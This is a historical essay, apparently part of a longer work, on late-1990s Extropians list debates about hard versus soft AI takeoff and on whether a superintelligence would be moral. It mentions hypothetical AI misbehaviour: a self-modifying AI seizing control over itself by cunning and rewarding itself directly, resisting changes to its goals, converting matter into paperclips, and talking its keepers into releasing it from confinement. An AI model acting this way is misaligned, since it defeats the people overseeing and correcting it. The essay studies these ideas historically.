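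Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument and worked out what it implied. If total computing power drives the economy, and keeps growing at the same rate even after computers are doing most of the work, the economy would double about every two years. The world economy of the 1990s grew by a few per cent a year, a rate that doubles output in roughly twenty years. Growth would therefore be about ten times as fast, and output would rise some thirtyfold in a decade. But an economy that doubles in two years grows by only about 6 per cent in two months. Hanson wasn't sure this was enough for Vinge's scenario, and it plainly falls short of a world transformed in "a month or two".

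Hanson did accept that rapid growth was possible. In the WTA's journal that June, Hanson (1998) argued in *Is a singularity just around the corner?* that the world economy has a slow mode of growth, in which people's impatience to consume limits investment, and a fast mode, in which only the world's wealth limits it. Historical trends suggested a switch to the fast mode in about 150 years. A new technology might bring the switch forward, but only by greatly raising the return on investment.

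Hanson's essay on Vinge dealt with the idea that each gain in intelligence speeds up the next. Some people, he wrote, picture an engineer whose task is to make itself 1 per cent smarter, and who finishes each round faster because the last one succeeded. If the first round takes a year and every round is equally hard, infinitely many rounds are over in 101 years. But if each round is just 1 per cent harder than the one before, every round takes a year and the engineer improves by a steady 1 per cent annually. Hanson thought that tasks do get harder, because people make the easy improvements first. Students learn to learn, yet the value of extra schooling eventually falls. Computers had made chip designers much more capable, but chips had kept improving at the same pace.

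Yudkowsky had a similar calculation on his website, and on 18 September Hanson picked it out as the closest thing he had seen to a coherent argument for explosive growth. In this calculation, human engineers take two years to double the speed of computers. Once computers as intelligent as people do the engineering, their first doubling also takes two years, but they then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on. This infinite series of doublings takes four years in total, at which point computing power is infinite.

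Hanson objected that the model made the doubling time depend on how much thinking goes into the work, which history did not support. The world's population had tripled since 1930 and the number of people working on hardware had grown, but the doubling time of hardware had not shortened in proportion to either. He doubted that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve it. Damien Sullivan, writing from the California Institute of Technology, added that the loop was already running, since engineers use each generation of chips to design the next. He could see why this would make growth exponential, but not why it would make it explosive.

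Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the passage only to illustrate positive feedback. He called it a pessimistic case because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought. Hanson responded that it might be far too optimistic in other ways, and that Yudkowsky had to answer the criticisms before using it as a lower bound. Hanson said it was the most technical argument about timing he had found on Yudkowsky's pages, and that the rest was "suggestive prose". He asked whether anyone else on the list found it persuasive. Peter McCluskey, another of the thirteen essayists, remarked that if Yudkowsky had understood the request, he would have done more than explain what his analysis did not consist of.

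### More's doubt and Yudkowsky's seed AI

Yudkowsky's main argument was about software, and it was a reply to More. In his essay, More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He had no doubt that people would build a human-level AI, but he doubted that it would quickly become far more intelligent than they were. He pointed out that the world already had plenty of human-level intelligence, and that human cognitive scientists had not used it to make themselves smarter. An AI that thought faster could do the work of a large community of researchers, he argued, but its speed would make little difference without better ideas about intelligence. It would also have to run experiments at the speed of the physical world, find money, and work with slower people and organisations.

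Yudkowsky (1998), in *Human AI to superhuman (Re: Max More)*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He replied that what he called a seed AI, a program that can understand and rewrite its own code, would already be well past human level if it had every human ability, because it would also have a computer's speed and exactness. He also argued that More's comparison with human scientists was misleading, because people cannot rewrite their own brains. Genes set the brain's design, the brain organises itself within it, and nothing a person learns changes that design.

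He described the AI's progress in terms of the raw power of its hardware, the efficiency of its code, and its intelligence. More intelligence lets the AI write more efficient code, and more efficient code gets more intelligence out of the same hardware. He expected progress to stall when the AI does not yet understand its own architecture, and then to "snap" upwards, passing human level without stopping there.

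How far the AI improved would depend on the hardware. If the programmers did a clumsy job, their first human-level AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain. Once it learned to run as efficiently as a brain, its original intelligence would take up only 1 per cent of the machine, and it could use the other 99 per cent to become smarter. If they did a very good job and the AI needed only a tenth of a brain's power, it would have no such spare capacity. Yudkowsky admitted that it might then stay at human level through two or three further doublings of hardware, and he put the upper limit on the delay at ten years. He also conceded to More that, since all human beings have roughly the same level of intelligence, that level might mark a general bottleneck and was as good a guess as any for where an AI would get stuck.

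Hanson asked what Yudkowsky based his claims on, if he wouldn't accept comparisons with other things that grow in intelligence. *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (Hanson, 1998) quotes Yudkowsky's answer, which was in effect that he had designed the thing and this was how he thought it would work. He added that the history of AI was "a few big wins in a vast wasteland of useless failures". If AI advances by a small number of great insights, one more might carry a program a very long way at once. Hanson replied that half a dozen insights would fit on one short page, and that anyone who read it would then be nearly as good at AI as the experts. Since this was far from true, he argued, AI must rest on many small insights that take years to accumulate. Yudkowsky responded with news of a biologist's work against the view that evolution proceeds only by many tiny mutations, although this was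 another analogy and he had just said that this was no time for them.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about what to measure. Yudkowsky said that he neither knew nor cared about "very rapid world economic growth", and that he was predicting a mind with a billion times the raw power of a human being. Hanson pointed out that machines already beat people by such factors at arithmetic. He proposed judging intelligence by the income a thinker could earn from solving real problems, and asked Yudkowsky to suggest another measure if he rejected this one.

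Each man had a fair objection to the other's argument. Hanson's evidence came from cases in which human minds, whose design was fixed, made the improvements, so it could not settle what a mind that redesigns itself would do. But Yudkowsky had only his own expectations about a program that did not exist. On 18 September he told the list that, given a Manhattan Project and computing power equal to a human brain, he thought he could have a transhuman intelligence running within five years. He expected the singularity between one hour and one year after that.

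### Bostrom's two thousand years in a day

*Singularity: The nanotech-uploading argument* (Bostrom, 1998), posted on 8 September, makes an argument meant to work even if nobody ever solves the problem of writing superhuman software. Bostrom assumed that in the first half of the twenty-first century engineers would have a general assembler, a device that can build almost anything molecule by molecule. They could use it to scan human minds and copy them into computers, which transhumanists call uploading, and to build computers fast enough to run the copies at high speed. Drexler had sketched a mechanical computer the size of a sugar cube with a million times the processing power of a brain.

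A mind running a million times faster than normal would live through about 2,700 years in one day. Bostrom's uploads would be copies of the best human brains, so they would almost certainly use that time to design better computers. They would control a laboratory that also worked at molecular speed, and would not have to wait for humans to do their experiments. If they had raw materials, they could build larger computers to run on and machines to fetch more materials, all in less than 24 hours. He concluded that the singularity would come no later than uploading and might come before it.

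The argument answers More's point about slow experiments, but only by assuming that nanotechnology comes first. Bryan Moss raised a different difficulty, writing that chaos seems to play an important part in the brain and that computers are bad at simulating chaotic systems. Moss concluded that running an upload on an ordinary computer might not work, and that running it faster would only make the errors worse.

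Bostrom's uploads would think faster than people, but not in a better way. A few days later, he explained to the list the difference between weak superintelligence, a human-like mind running at high speed, and strong superintelligence, which is also superior in quality, in the way that a human mind surpasses a dog's however fast the dog thinks. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, which he revised that October, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and argued that people would probably build one in the first third of the twenty-first century.

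He based this on an estimate of the brain's computing power. A brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with some 5,000 synapses that carry about a hundred signals a second, and each signal holds perhaps five bits. Multiplying these gives roughly 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second. Moravec had estimated 10<sup>14</sup> from the computing needed to do the retina's work. If processing speed doubled every 12 to 18 months, the best supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. The software might then come from imitating how the brain learns.

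### Vinge's odds and the end of the debate

Hanson did not answer the uploading argument, because he thought Vinge had disavowed it and he was trying to keep everybody on Vinge's version. This baffled Yudkowsky, who wrote that Vinge's idea was too abstract to test and that the only way to debate it was to fill it in with a particular AI design. Hanson said the point had been for Vinge to flesh out his own claims, and that failing this he would settle for a consensus that Vinge hadn't supported them. Yudkowsky replied that the singularity was a real event that happens to civilisations, and that Vinge had only noticed it. He said Hanson was asking about Vinge's singularity, while he himself was asking about "*Earth's* Singularity".

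On 16 September Hanson posted a message from Vinge, who did not think he had ruled out Bostrom's uploads at all. He liked uploading, because it gets round most people's reasons for thinking that machine intelligence is impossible. He sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a "hard takeoff" and a "soft takeoff", meaning a sudden transition or a gradual one. Then, while calling it foolish to bet, he ranked them as of the previous morning:

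1. A very hard takeoff, from a system with its intelligence spread finely across many small processors.
2. No singularity, because people never get past software engineering and cannot manage complexity.
3. Intelligence amplification, in which people and computers together become more than human, tied with "Metaman", in which humanity and its technology form a single larger organism, probably with a very gentle takeoff.

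The runner-up came from Vinge himself. In his written replies he had called it "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the idea that the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware. Each thousandfold gain in hardware would then add the same fixed amount to software, so exponential progress in chips would give only linear progress in programs. Vinge did not claim that this was true, but he would bet on it if engineers of very powerful systems went on writing deterministic programs. If they turned to non-deterministic methods borrowed from biology, he thought the singularity was probably on its way.

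Vinge also hoped he was wrong to favour the hard-takeoff scenario. In the same replies he wrote that a soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", and that a hard takeoff during an arms race would be one of the few really deadly developments. He imagined two states, each convinced that the first to reach superintelligence would win for good, taking bigger chances as the race entered its last hours. He thought this might be a real extinction event. No one else in the debate described so concretely how superhuman machines might kill everyone, and his account did not require the machines to want to. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had begun to argue elsewhere about what such machines would want.

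Within the hour Hanson gave up on his plan, writing "O.K. Uncle". He said he had been mistaken to think Vinge's concept was specific enough to focus a discussion. Vinge seemed to him to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did, and to be unwilling to defend his dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast, which were not part of the concept. Hanson compared him to Drexler, who had written at length about nanotechnology but had never, as far as Hanson knew, publicly defended his private opinions about its timing. Hanson still had not changed his view on whether growth would jump.

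Other subscribers were getting tired of the debate. On 18 September Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible, in which each expert sees the singularity in terms of his own profession. Drexler sees it as control over matter, and Hanson sees it as something that must obey the laws of economics. Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the outstanding questions by flipping a coin.

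Hanson and Yudkowsky continued after the debate officially ended, and their exchange produced the clearest statement of their disagreement. In late September Hanson proposed a simple model, which Yudkowsky quoted in his reply. An AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 per cent better. As it improves, it gets through ideas faster, but it tries the easiest and most promising ones first, so the remaining ones are harder. If each success takes less than 10 per cent more work than the last, the AI speeds up, and if it takes more, the AI slows down. Yudkowsky did not accept this picture of gradual steps. In a message forwarded to the list on 1 October, he wrote that he was thinking of a series of AIs that human programmers build one after another. Each would either reach its full potential within hours or get stuck in a run that would take centuries,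 and the first to succeed would look like an explosion from outside.

### Fast and slow

On 17 September Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only person in the debate willing to defend explosive growth. Yudkowsky objected that he was not alone and named Moravec and Drexler, neither of whom had taken part. He could have named Bostrom, who nine days earlier had described the whole transformation as happening within a single day, or Vinge, who had just ranked a very hard takeoff first.

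A student in London, a professor in San Diego and Yudkowsky expected a sudden change. More in Los Angeles, Sullivan in Pasadena, Sandberg in Sweden and Hanson at Berkeley argued against them. Of the main disputants, only Hanson lived in the Bay Area. Sandberg, who later joined Bostrom's institute at Oxford, had argued in his essay that research and early prototypes would precede superintelligence, and that there would be competing groups. He also argued that modern technology needs so many kinds of specialist that a small group can hardly get far ahead of everyone else in everything. He guessed that the smallest group able to keep developing on its own would be between the population of a small nation and the entire world economy.

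In 1998, Bostrom's view on the speed of takeoff was closer to Yudkowsky's than to that of Sandberg, his collaborator in the WTA. This counts against the idea that each side of the Atlantic had its own doctrine from the start, and against the idea that the Extropians all shared one.

Hanson and Yudkowsky resumed the argument in 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. In the collected posts, Yudkowsky's chapters include "Recursive Self-Improvement" and "Hard Takeoff", and Hanson's include "Beware Hockey-Stick Plans".

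## Bostrom and Yudkowsky on whether a superintelligence would be moral, 1997–1999

In the September 1998 debate on Vinge's singularity, Bostrom and Yudkowsky both expected a sudden change. Within three months they were arguing on the Extropians list about what a superhuman mind would want to do, a subject Bostrom had raised there almost two years earlier.

### A mind that can rewire itself

On 28 January 1997, in *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) asked subscribers to imagine a superintelligence with full control over its own machinery. It might use a robot arm to rewire itself, or rewrite its own program. It would also understand its own design as well as a superb future neuroscientist might understand a brain. He called such a system "autopotent" and thought superintelligences would tend to be like this, because they would easily gain knowledge of themselves and might gain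 power over themselves, with human permission or through cunning.

Bostrom considered what would happen if the makers of this system tried to motivate it with pleasure and pain, for example by promising it a reward for solving a difficult physics problem. He pointed out that if the system ultimately wanted the reward, it could get it much more efficiently by turning on the pleasure directly, at full intensity and for as long as it liked. It could even put itself into exactly the state it would have been in after solving the problem. It would then lose all interest in physics. He concluded that no stable autopotent agent could be "an egoistic hedonist".

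His remedy was to give the system a goal outside itself. A machine whose goal is to solve the problem has no reason to make itself feel pleased or falsely believe that it has found the solution, because neither would solve the problem.

Bostrom also distrusted a popular idea that superintelligences would be spiritual or intellectual beings who pursue knowledge for its own sake. He argued that a mind able to attach pleasure to any activity might as well attach it to a useful one. He allowed that there might be subtle answers to this, but warned against assuming that the laws of human psychology would carry over to machines. He ended by discussing people who can choose their own desires, for example with drugs. What they want would then depend on what they want to want. He concluded that anyone trying to predict the distant future would need to know the physical limits, as well as the higher-order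 desires of whoever held the most power when such technologies arrived.

In the first replies, Max M Rasmussen, who signed himself a new-media director, worried more about human motives, since one madman with a recipe for self-copying nanomachines could destroy the world. Sandberg agreed that this was a big problem, but thought changing people's goals was probably much harder than building nanotechnology or AI.

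Hanson (1997), in *Superintelligences' motivation*, took up the puzzle itself. He suggested that a system could prefer stability in one of the areas under its control, so that it wants to do what you say "and wants to continue to want this". He credited the idea to Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*. The next day Bostrom agreed and corrected himself. He had already suggested that the system might regard tampering with its own motives as bad, but he had wrongly called this an external value. He then sorted the things a mind might value into four kinds:

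- internal states, such as pleasure or believing a theorem;
- internal sequences, such as believing a theorem as a result of having checked it;
- external states, such as complexity in the world;
- external sequences, such as complexity that evolution produced without human intervention.

The distinction between states and sequences matters for a machine that can rewire itself. If it values only being in a certain state, it can take a shortcut there, but the shortcut doesn't satisfy it if it values reaching that state by a certain route.

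That October, in a thread about whether immortals would get bored, Bostrom accepted that intelligent people tend to be interested in more things than stupid people. But he thought this was a fact about human psychology, not part of what intelligence is, since some highly intelligent people find nothing interesting when they are depressed. His later argument about morality has the same form.

In *FAQ*, a draft answer he posted on 4 August 1998, Bostrom (1998) defined superintelligence as a mind that far surpasses the best human brains in science, wisdom and social skills. He left open what it runs on and whether it is conscious, and he did not require it to have good intentions. For him, "the big question" was how to maximise the chances that superintelligences would benefit humans and not harm them. He thought computer scientists could not answer it alone and would need help from philosophers,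 economists, military strategists and legislators.

### Yudkowsky's chain of logic

Yudkowsky's answer to that question was that people should leave it to the superintelligence. In September 1998 he put online *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a plan for building a superhuman machine. In *Singularity Analysis* (1998), he called it a "200K-tome", meaning about 200 kilobytes of text. In *SITE*, the message announcing the plan, he credited More with provoking him to write it by doubting that human-level AI would lead to superhuman AI. The plan included a section on "Interim Goal Systems" and another titled "The Prime Directive: No Asimov Laws". In Isaac Asimov's science fiction, engineers build laws into robots that forbid them to harm people. Yudkowsky thought that builders should not put such laws into AI.

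He explained why in December, in a thread called "Singularity: Individual, Borg, Death?", after a subscriber named Paul Hughes said that he would choose survival over logic every time. On 2 December Yudkowsky (1998) answered that he did not trust the goals people are born with, because those goals serve evolution's purposes and not people's own. Someone who puts survival first, he wrote, is "just embracing a set of genetic puppet strings". He wanted "the real answers, not evolution's trick questions". He believed that goals correspond to something real, as what we see usually corresponds to physical objects, so that choosing the wrong goal is like having a hallucination.

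He also thought that a rapid singularity was best for humanity. As technology advanced, it would take fewer resources either to start a singularity or to destroy the world, until one person with nanotechnology could do either. Delay would not reduce the number of dangers and would give people more time to fall into one. The important thing was for the higher intelligence to exist: "After that, I've handed over the responsibility."

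Another subscriber, Alejandro Dubrovsky, asked to see the logic. Yudkowsky (1998) set it out in three steps. He began with no goals. He then considered two possibilities, that at least one goal has some value or that none does. If none does, every choice is worth the same, so that possibility doesn't affect any decision. Suppose the probability that something has value is *p*, and that in that case one action is worth *a* and another *b*. Their expected values are *pa* and *pb*, so the first is better whenever *a* is greater than *b*, however small *p* is, provided it isn't zero. He could therefore act as if something had value without having proved it. In the last step he linked this unknown goal to something people could do. He thought a superintelligence could work out what the goal is and "would do what's right", or at least he did not see anything else for it to do.

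He listed two further assumptions, which he did not count as part of the chain but thought necessary for any rational debate about morality. The first, LA1, was that moral questions have real answers that are the same for every observer and independent of anyone's opinion. He reasoned that if this was false, he could do whatever he wanted, and he wanted to behave as if it were true. The second, RA1, was "I don't know what the objective morality is and neither do you."

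### Bostrom's objection and the quarrel over values

On 4 December Bostrom replied that the argument was interesting but unsound, because RA1 was false. People may not know the moral facts in detail or with certainty, but that doesn't mean they know nothing. Probably everyone on the list knew that it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun, and together they could write down many more such truths. If so, it might also matter morally that people now alive get the chance to survive the singularity. He was "pretty sure" that if postponing it by a year would dramatically raise everyone's chances, the right thing to do would be to wait.

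Three hours later Yudkowsky conceded that if RA1 was wrong, his argument failed too. But he would not say he knew torture was wrong, only that it was, "with at least 90% probability, not right". He thought it unlikely but conceivable that pain is morally neutral or stimulates some valuable kind of thought. He said he would still "cheerfully shoot such a torturer".

The rest of the dispute depended on Yudkowsky's answer about waiting a year. He argued that if protecting the living was the moral thing to do, the minds that came after the singularity would be "bound by the same reasoning". They would ignore that reasoning if they found a mistake in it. If morality did not bind them, "we have a REAL problem", but he saw no way to find out without trying it. He asked Bostrom why people should impose their moral guesses on minds that would know better.

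Bostrom's response survives in the passages Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on 6 December. Bostrom was not at all certain that a superintelligent being must be moral. He noted that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and he didn't see why this should become impossible above some threshold of intelligence. He was willing to grant that a sufficiently intelligent mind would recognise good and bad, but thought it a separate question whether it would be "motivated to act in accordance with these moral convictions". He concluded that people should build strong moral drives into superintelligences.

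Yudkowsky sent two answers within forty minutes. In one, about RA1, Yudkowsky (1998) accepted that a person may know something without being completely certain of it, and thought that he and Bostrom were "basically in agreement". In the other, he called Bostrom's proposal "exactly the wrong answer". He asked what would happen if the builders got the values wrong or two of the values conflicted. He also asked Bostrom to define "human". Under a rigid definition, he suggested, a machine whose goal was human survival might keep people alive for billions of years, forbid them to upload or even relieve their boredom, and leave them screaming, which he thought worse than a quick death.

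Yudkowsky's deeper objection concerned what he called the trajectory. He argued that a mind that keeps improving itself will either correct its builders' errors or magnify them, and he hoped that a mind seeking correct answers would correct them. He gave a 1 per cent chance that built-in constraints could lead to "paradise" where the alternative was extermination. People who enhanced their own intelligence would need the same constraints, and he put the chance of making those last at another 1 per cent, for a combined chance of one in ten thousand. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that people could not stop, though they might get run over trying to slow it down.

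Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that people should latch on to the truck early, while it was still slow, and try to get into the driver's seat. He argued that a superintelligence would be able to work out whatever moral system people have, even if it exists only in how they use words like "good" and "right", and see how they meant it to apply in particular cases. The builders therefore had to define a moral system that placed great value on human survival and on people's gradual change into posthumans, and give the machine a strong desire to live by it. They could also include safeguards, such as a clause that let humans or their descendants overrule the other rules by democratic decision. If the builders got it wrong, he wrote, "then possibly we're fucked".

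Yudkowsky had written that it would be immoral to make sure superintelligences were kind to human beings. Bostrom replied that even if it were slightly immoral to give special weight to human survival, he would still do it, "simply because we want to survive". He argued that the universe had enough resources to be generous to a few humans who refused to upload, and that sparing them was also a sensible precaution by Yudkowsky's own standards, in case human life turned out to have great moral value. When Yudkowsky pressed him on how to control a superintelligence, Bostrom said he hoped to write a paper about it over the Christmas holiday.

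Another subscriber, John Clark, objected that hard-wiring actions into an AI might drive it insane, and that nobody can outsmart something vastly more intelligent. Bostrom agreed that coercion was the wrong method. "If nobody wants to commit crimes, you don't need any police," he wrote, and he proposed choosing the machines' values so that they would not want to hurt anyone.

### The two arguments, premise by premise

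Neither man set out his whole case in one place. Yudkowsky's comes to this:

1. Either some goal is objectively worth pursuing, or nothing is and no choice matters.
2. Human beings do not know what that goal is.
3. A superintelligence could find out.
4. A superintelligence that found out would act on it.
5. Therefore people should create a superintelligence as soon as they can and leave its goals to it.

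The opening premise omits the possibility that people still care about things if there is no objective morality. Paul Hughes wanted to survive, so for him a future in which everyone dies is worse than one in which they don't, whether or not morality is objective. The case without objective value therefore still matters to his decisions. Yudkowsky replied that without objective morality he was free to act as he wanted, and he wanted to act as if it existed, but Hughes would then be equally free to choose survival.

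Bostrom first attacked the claim that humans are ignorant of morality, but that claim mattered less than either of them supposed. Yudkowsky allowed that people can have probable moral knowledge, and they could use it to decide, for example, whether to wait a year. His only defence was that a superintelligence would have the same knowledge and act on it better. His argument therefore rests on the claim that a superintelligence would do what it knew to be right.

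In December 1998 Yudkowsky gave almost no support for the claim that a superintelligence would follow objective morality, except that he didn't see what else it would do. In January 1999 he explained that by "objective morality" he meant an unknown physical object that roughly corresponds to human goals "and which motivates superintelligences". By this definition, a superintelligence is sure to follow objective morality if objective morality exists. But then nobody has much reason to believe that it exists, so the definition only moves Bostrom's doubt to that premise.

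Bostrom's argument runs as follows:

1. A sufficiently intelligent mind can recognise what is good and bad.
2. Recognising what is good does not by itself make a mind want to do it.
3. What a superintelligence wants therefore depends on what its builders put into it.
4. People want to survive, and their survival may also matter morally.
5. Therefore the builders should give it a strong desire to live by a moral system that values human survival.

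Bostrom cited clever, wicked people as evidence that a mind can know what is good without wanting it. This evidence comes from human psychology, which he had told the list in 1997 not to trust as a guide to machines, and it shows nothing directly about minds far above the human level. But his warning stands if even a few of the superintelligences that people were likely to build might not be moral, while Yudkowsky's policy was safe only if all of them would be. Bostrom's argument also did not depend on whether morality is objective. On 11 December Bostrom (1998) told Dubrovsky that he was not claiming there were objective truths in ethics, only that if there were, one of them was fairly surely that torture for fun is wrong.

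The weak point in Bostrom's case is the step from "morality will not come by itself" to "the builders can put it in", because he had no method for putting it in. His reply to the nightmare about the word "human" was that a superintelligence would understand what people had meant. That helps only if the builders have already made it care about what they meant, and not just about what they wrote down. Yudkowsky's suspicion that a self-improving mind would not keep its original values also remained unanswered, and they returned to it in February.

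On 6 December, Paul Hughes quoted Yudkowsky, then nineteen, as saying that he had never proposed to exterminate humanity himself, but would default to the opinions of superintelligences even if he knew that everyone would die as a result.

### Does a superintelligence need goals?

Three days after Bostrom announced that the transhumanist FAQ was finished, he and Yudkowsky were arguing again in a thread about additions to it. Bostrom had written that a being with a fundamental value by definition doesn't want to change it. He argued that it would not look for a way around the value, just as Yudkowsky wasn't trying to abolish his survival instinct despite knowing that evolution had produced it.

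Yudkowsky replied that he was trying to do exactly that. He argued that an instinct evolution had selected because it aided reproduction was very unlikely to match the right thing to do. He compared choice to a heat engine, because choice depends on differences in desirability as the engine depends on differences in temperature. Unless a mind was certain that all goals were equally good, he said, it would find some more likely to be right than others and adopt them. He claimed to have derived this result in a formal system. He then asked Bostrom to concede that if a mind never wants to change its fundamental values, as Bostrom held, Yudkowsky would not need to add safeguards against such changes.

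Bostrom tested Yudkowsky's position in a passage that Yudkowsky quoted. He suggested that if superintelligences were to have completely unfettered intellects, Yudkowsky should not mind requiring them to start with respect for human rights as a fundamental value. If an objective morality exists and any free mind would find and follow it, a starting value could do no lasting harm. Yudkowsky answered that a mind able to reason about its own goals would form new ones, which could conflict with whatever its builders had given it.

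On 25 February Yudkowsky went further and proposed setting aside objective morality, since his claims held with or without it. He said he could write an AI that operated without initial goals, and he saw no reason to add any. He argued that any system able to reason about its own reasoning and learn from experience could make choices. It might come to believe in objective morality, self-preservation, or whatever its programmers told it. Superintelligences, he wrote, "probably don't have goal systems, period", because separate goals are an accident of how human minds work. In his view, since choices follow from what a mind knows, they change as the mind becomes more intelligent, perhaps only "in the third decimal place". He thought an absolutely constant goal system was a chimera.

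Two days later Bostrom answered that intelligent behaviour means "smart, purposeful action". Explaining an action as purposeful means naming the agent's purpose and its plans for achieving it, so anything that behaves intelligently has goals by definition. Emotions, unlike goals, are not necessary. A cold, shrewd military commander may do his job efficiently without feeling anything, but he still has to know that he is trying to defeat the enemy.

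This answers the claim that superintelligences would have no goals, if "goal" means the outcome a system is trying to bring about. It doesn't address Yudkowsky's claim about design, since a machine could pursue outcomes without a separate part that stores them. It also doesn't show that the outcomes would stay the same, because the definition of intelligence doesn't prevent the commander from having a different goal next year.

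They spent the following week debating whether an AI's values would last. Bostrom thought that builders could handle machines of roughly human intelligence by confining them or having a group of people watch them, so only a seriously superhuman and malicious mind would be dangerous. Yudkowsky replied that the AIs' goals would then have to survive into the superhuman stage, and that they wouldn't: "The AIs will keep changing on you and you'll keep shutting them down."

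On 1 March Bostrom made his claim more precise. He said that fundamental values can change, for example at puberty, but not through rational choice, except in a special case involving mind-scanning. Yudkowsky, who had pointed to religious conversion as a counterexample, now asked whether a New Age believer who became an agnostic hadn't made a rational choice, and whether "fundamental" simply meant whichever values don't change. Bostrom said that believing in the healing power of crystals is a mistaken factual opinion, not a value. Yudkowsky suspected him of "conforming the facts to the theory", and Bostrom was still replying on 4 March.

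Yudkowsky had found a real difficulty. If every rational change of mind counts as a change of factual belief, and only what is left counts as fundamental value, no example could refute Bostrom's claim. But Bostrom could have made his point without any claim about human beings, and he later did.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

Yudkowsky gradually gave up his position over the next two years. On 24 March 1999 he told the list that he had "decoupled" his interim goal systems from the concept of objective morality. The AI now only had to assume that in any choice one option was the "most correct", and readers could add "to the AI" after that phrase if they wished.

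Yudkowsky had taken the larger step by September 2000, when he was a research fellow at the new Singularity Institute. In a discussion with Samantha Atkins and Dan Fabulich, he said he now believed, though he had not two years earlier, that programmers could give an AI default goals to follow if there turned out to be no "meaning of life". He described this as a split between a case in which morality is objective and one in which it is subjective. Because he had already adopted this split himself, he thought an AI could hold it too without sliding back to the old view. He also said he was convinced he needed to write a web page about Friendly AI, his name for an AI built to remain benevolent towards humans as it improves itself. The result was *Creating Friendly AI* (2001).

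By December 2004, Yudkowsky was describing his old view as a plain error. On SL4, a smaller list he had founded for discussing superhuman intelligence, he wrote that he would have been just as mistaken about "the inevitable benevolence of SIs" if people on the Extropians list had not bugged him about it. He blamed his parents and "a number of annoying other people", who had repeatedly told him that intelligence has nothing to do with morality or emotional maturity. He thought that this was false of human beings, and that defending the opposite view had prepared him to make the mistake about machines.

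This account may help to explain why Bostrom failed to persuade Yudkowsky in 1998, though this is a guess. Bostrom's example of the clever, wicked human resembled an argument that Yudkowsky had heard from his family for years and already thought was a fallacy.

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) described realising in late 2002 that nature "was still allowed to kill" him even if he did everything he was supposed to do, and that he had to stop and admit he did not yet know how to build a safe AI. He had already abandoned the idea that superintelligences would be moral of their own accord, and he now lost his confidence that he was ready to make one moral himself.

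There is no direct evidence that Bostrom's replies caused any of this. The timing is suggestive, since Yudkowsky announced the first change less than three weeks after the thread with Bostrom, and the default goals he accepted in 2000 look like a cautious version of what Bostrom had asked for. But Yudkowsky had set objective morality aside during the argument because he thought his case didn't need it. In 2000 he attributed the change to his own reasoning, and he was arguing with Atkins when he decided to write about Friendly AI. In 2004 he discussed how the Extropians' criticism had affected him but didn't mention anyone who had talked him out of his mistake. Bostrom may have raised doubts that took a year or more to change Yudkowsky's mind, but the messages can be explained without supposing this.

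Whatever the cause, Yudkowsky came to share the doubt Bostrom had expressed in December 1998 that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. In a later list of his basic claims, quoted by the economist Bryan Caplan, Yudkowsky wrote that AIs are "not automatically nice" and that "moral internalism is false". Moral internalism is the view that recognising what is right involves having some motive to do it, and his old argument had depended on something like it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised his doubt into the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that a mind at more or less any level of intelligence could have more or less any final goal. The two also wrote a chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, on how to keep AI safe and whether machines could deserve moral consideration.

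### Paperclips

Bostrom returned to the subject in print in 2003, after moving to Oxford. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* kept one part of what Yudkowsky had believed. To the extent that moral questions have answers that can be reached by reasoning, Bostrom argued, a superintelligence would answer them better than people do, and people could ask it to work out what they would have wanted after long reflection. But its designers would choose its original motives, and he wrote that "our entire future may hinge" on that choice.

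Bostrom introduced the paperclip example to show that a machine's motives need not resemble human ones. A superintelligence's only goal might be "something completely arbitrary, such as to manufacture as many paperclips as possible", and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he used the example to warn that a well-meaning team of programmers could make a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine could then turn first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. The example illustrates both Bostrom's 1998 argument that great intelligence does not guarantee decent aims and Yudkowsky's question about what would happen if the builders got the aims wrong.

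Bostrom also restated his claim about lasting values, without the definition that had caused trouble in 1999. Suppose an agent's top goal is X, and it considers turning itself into an agent that wants Y. It judges this option by how far it would help to achieve X. An agent that no longer wants X will do less to bring it about, so the change is generally irrational. Likewise, a person who plans to become someone who wants to hurt you is not your friend. Bostrom now admitted that human beings, with their competing drives, may not have a top goal, so the reasoning need not apply to them. This answers Yudkowsky's point about religious converts. The reasoning does apply to a machine with an explicit top goal, which Bostrom took as a good reason to build one. In September 2000 Yudkowsky had said that a "crystalline" system of low-level goals could easily be dangerous, so the two still disagreed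 about design.

Bostrom had moved toward Yudkowsky's position on timing. In 1998 he had said only that sooner might be a good rule of thumb, and that people should take as many precautions as they had time for. In the 2003 paper he argued that if nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive its dangers and then those of superintelligence, whereas a superintelligence that came first could help with other dangers. He concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

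Bostrom cited Yudkowsky in the paper for the idea that the top goal should be friendliness, and for an experiment on whether an AI confined to a text screen could persuade its keepers to release it. He gave no source for the paperclips. That is some reason to think the example was his own, though people seldom cite a source for an image they picked up in conversation or on a mailing list. Yudkowsky was using it by December 2004, when he told a subscriber to SL4 that AI was likely to "turn the solar system into paperclips", also without giving a source. Bostrom's paper put the example in print, but that doesn't establish which of them thought of it first.

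## Two drafts of 2001: Friendly AI and existential risks

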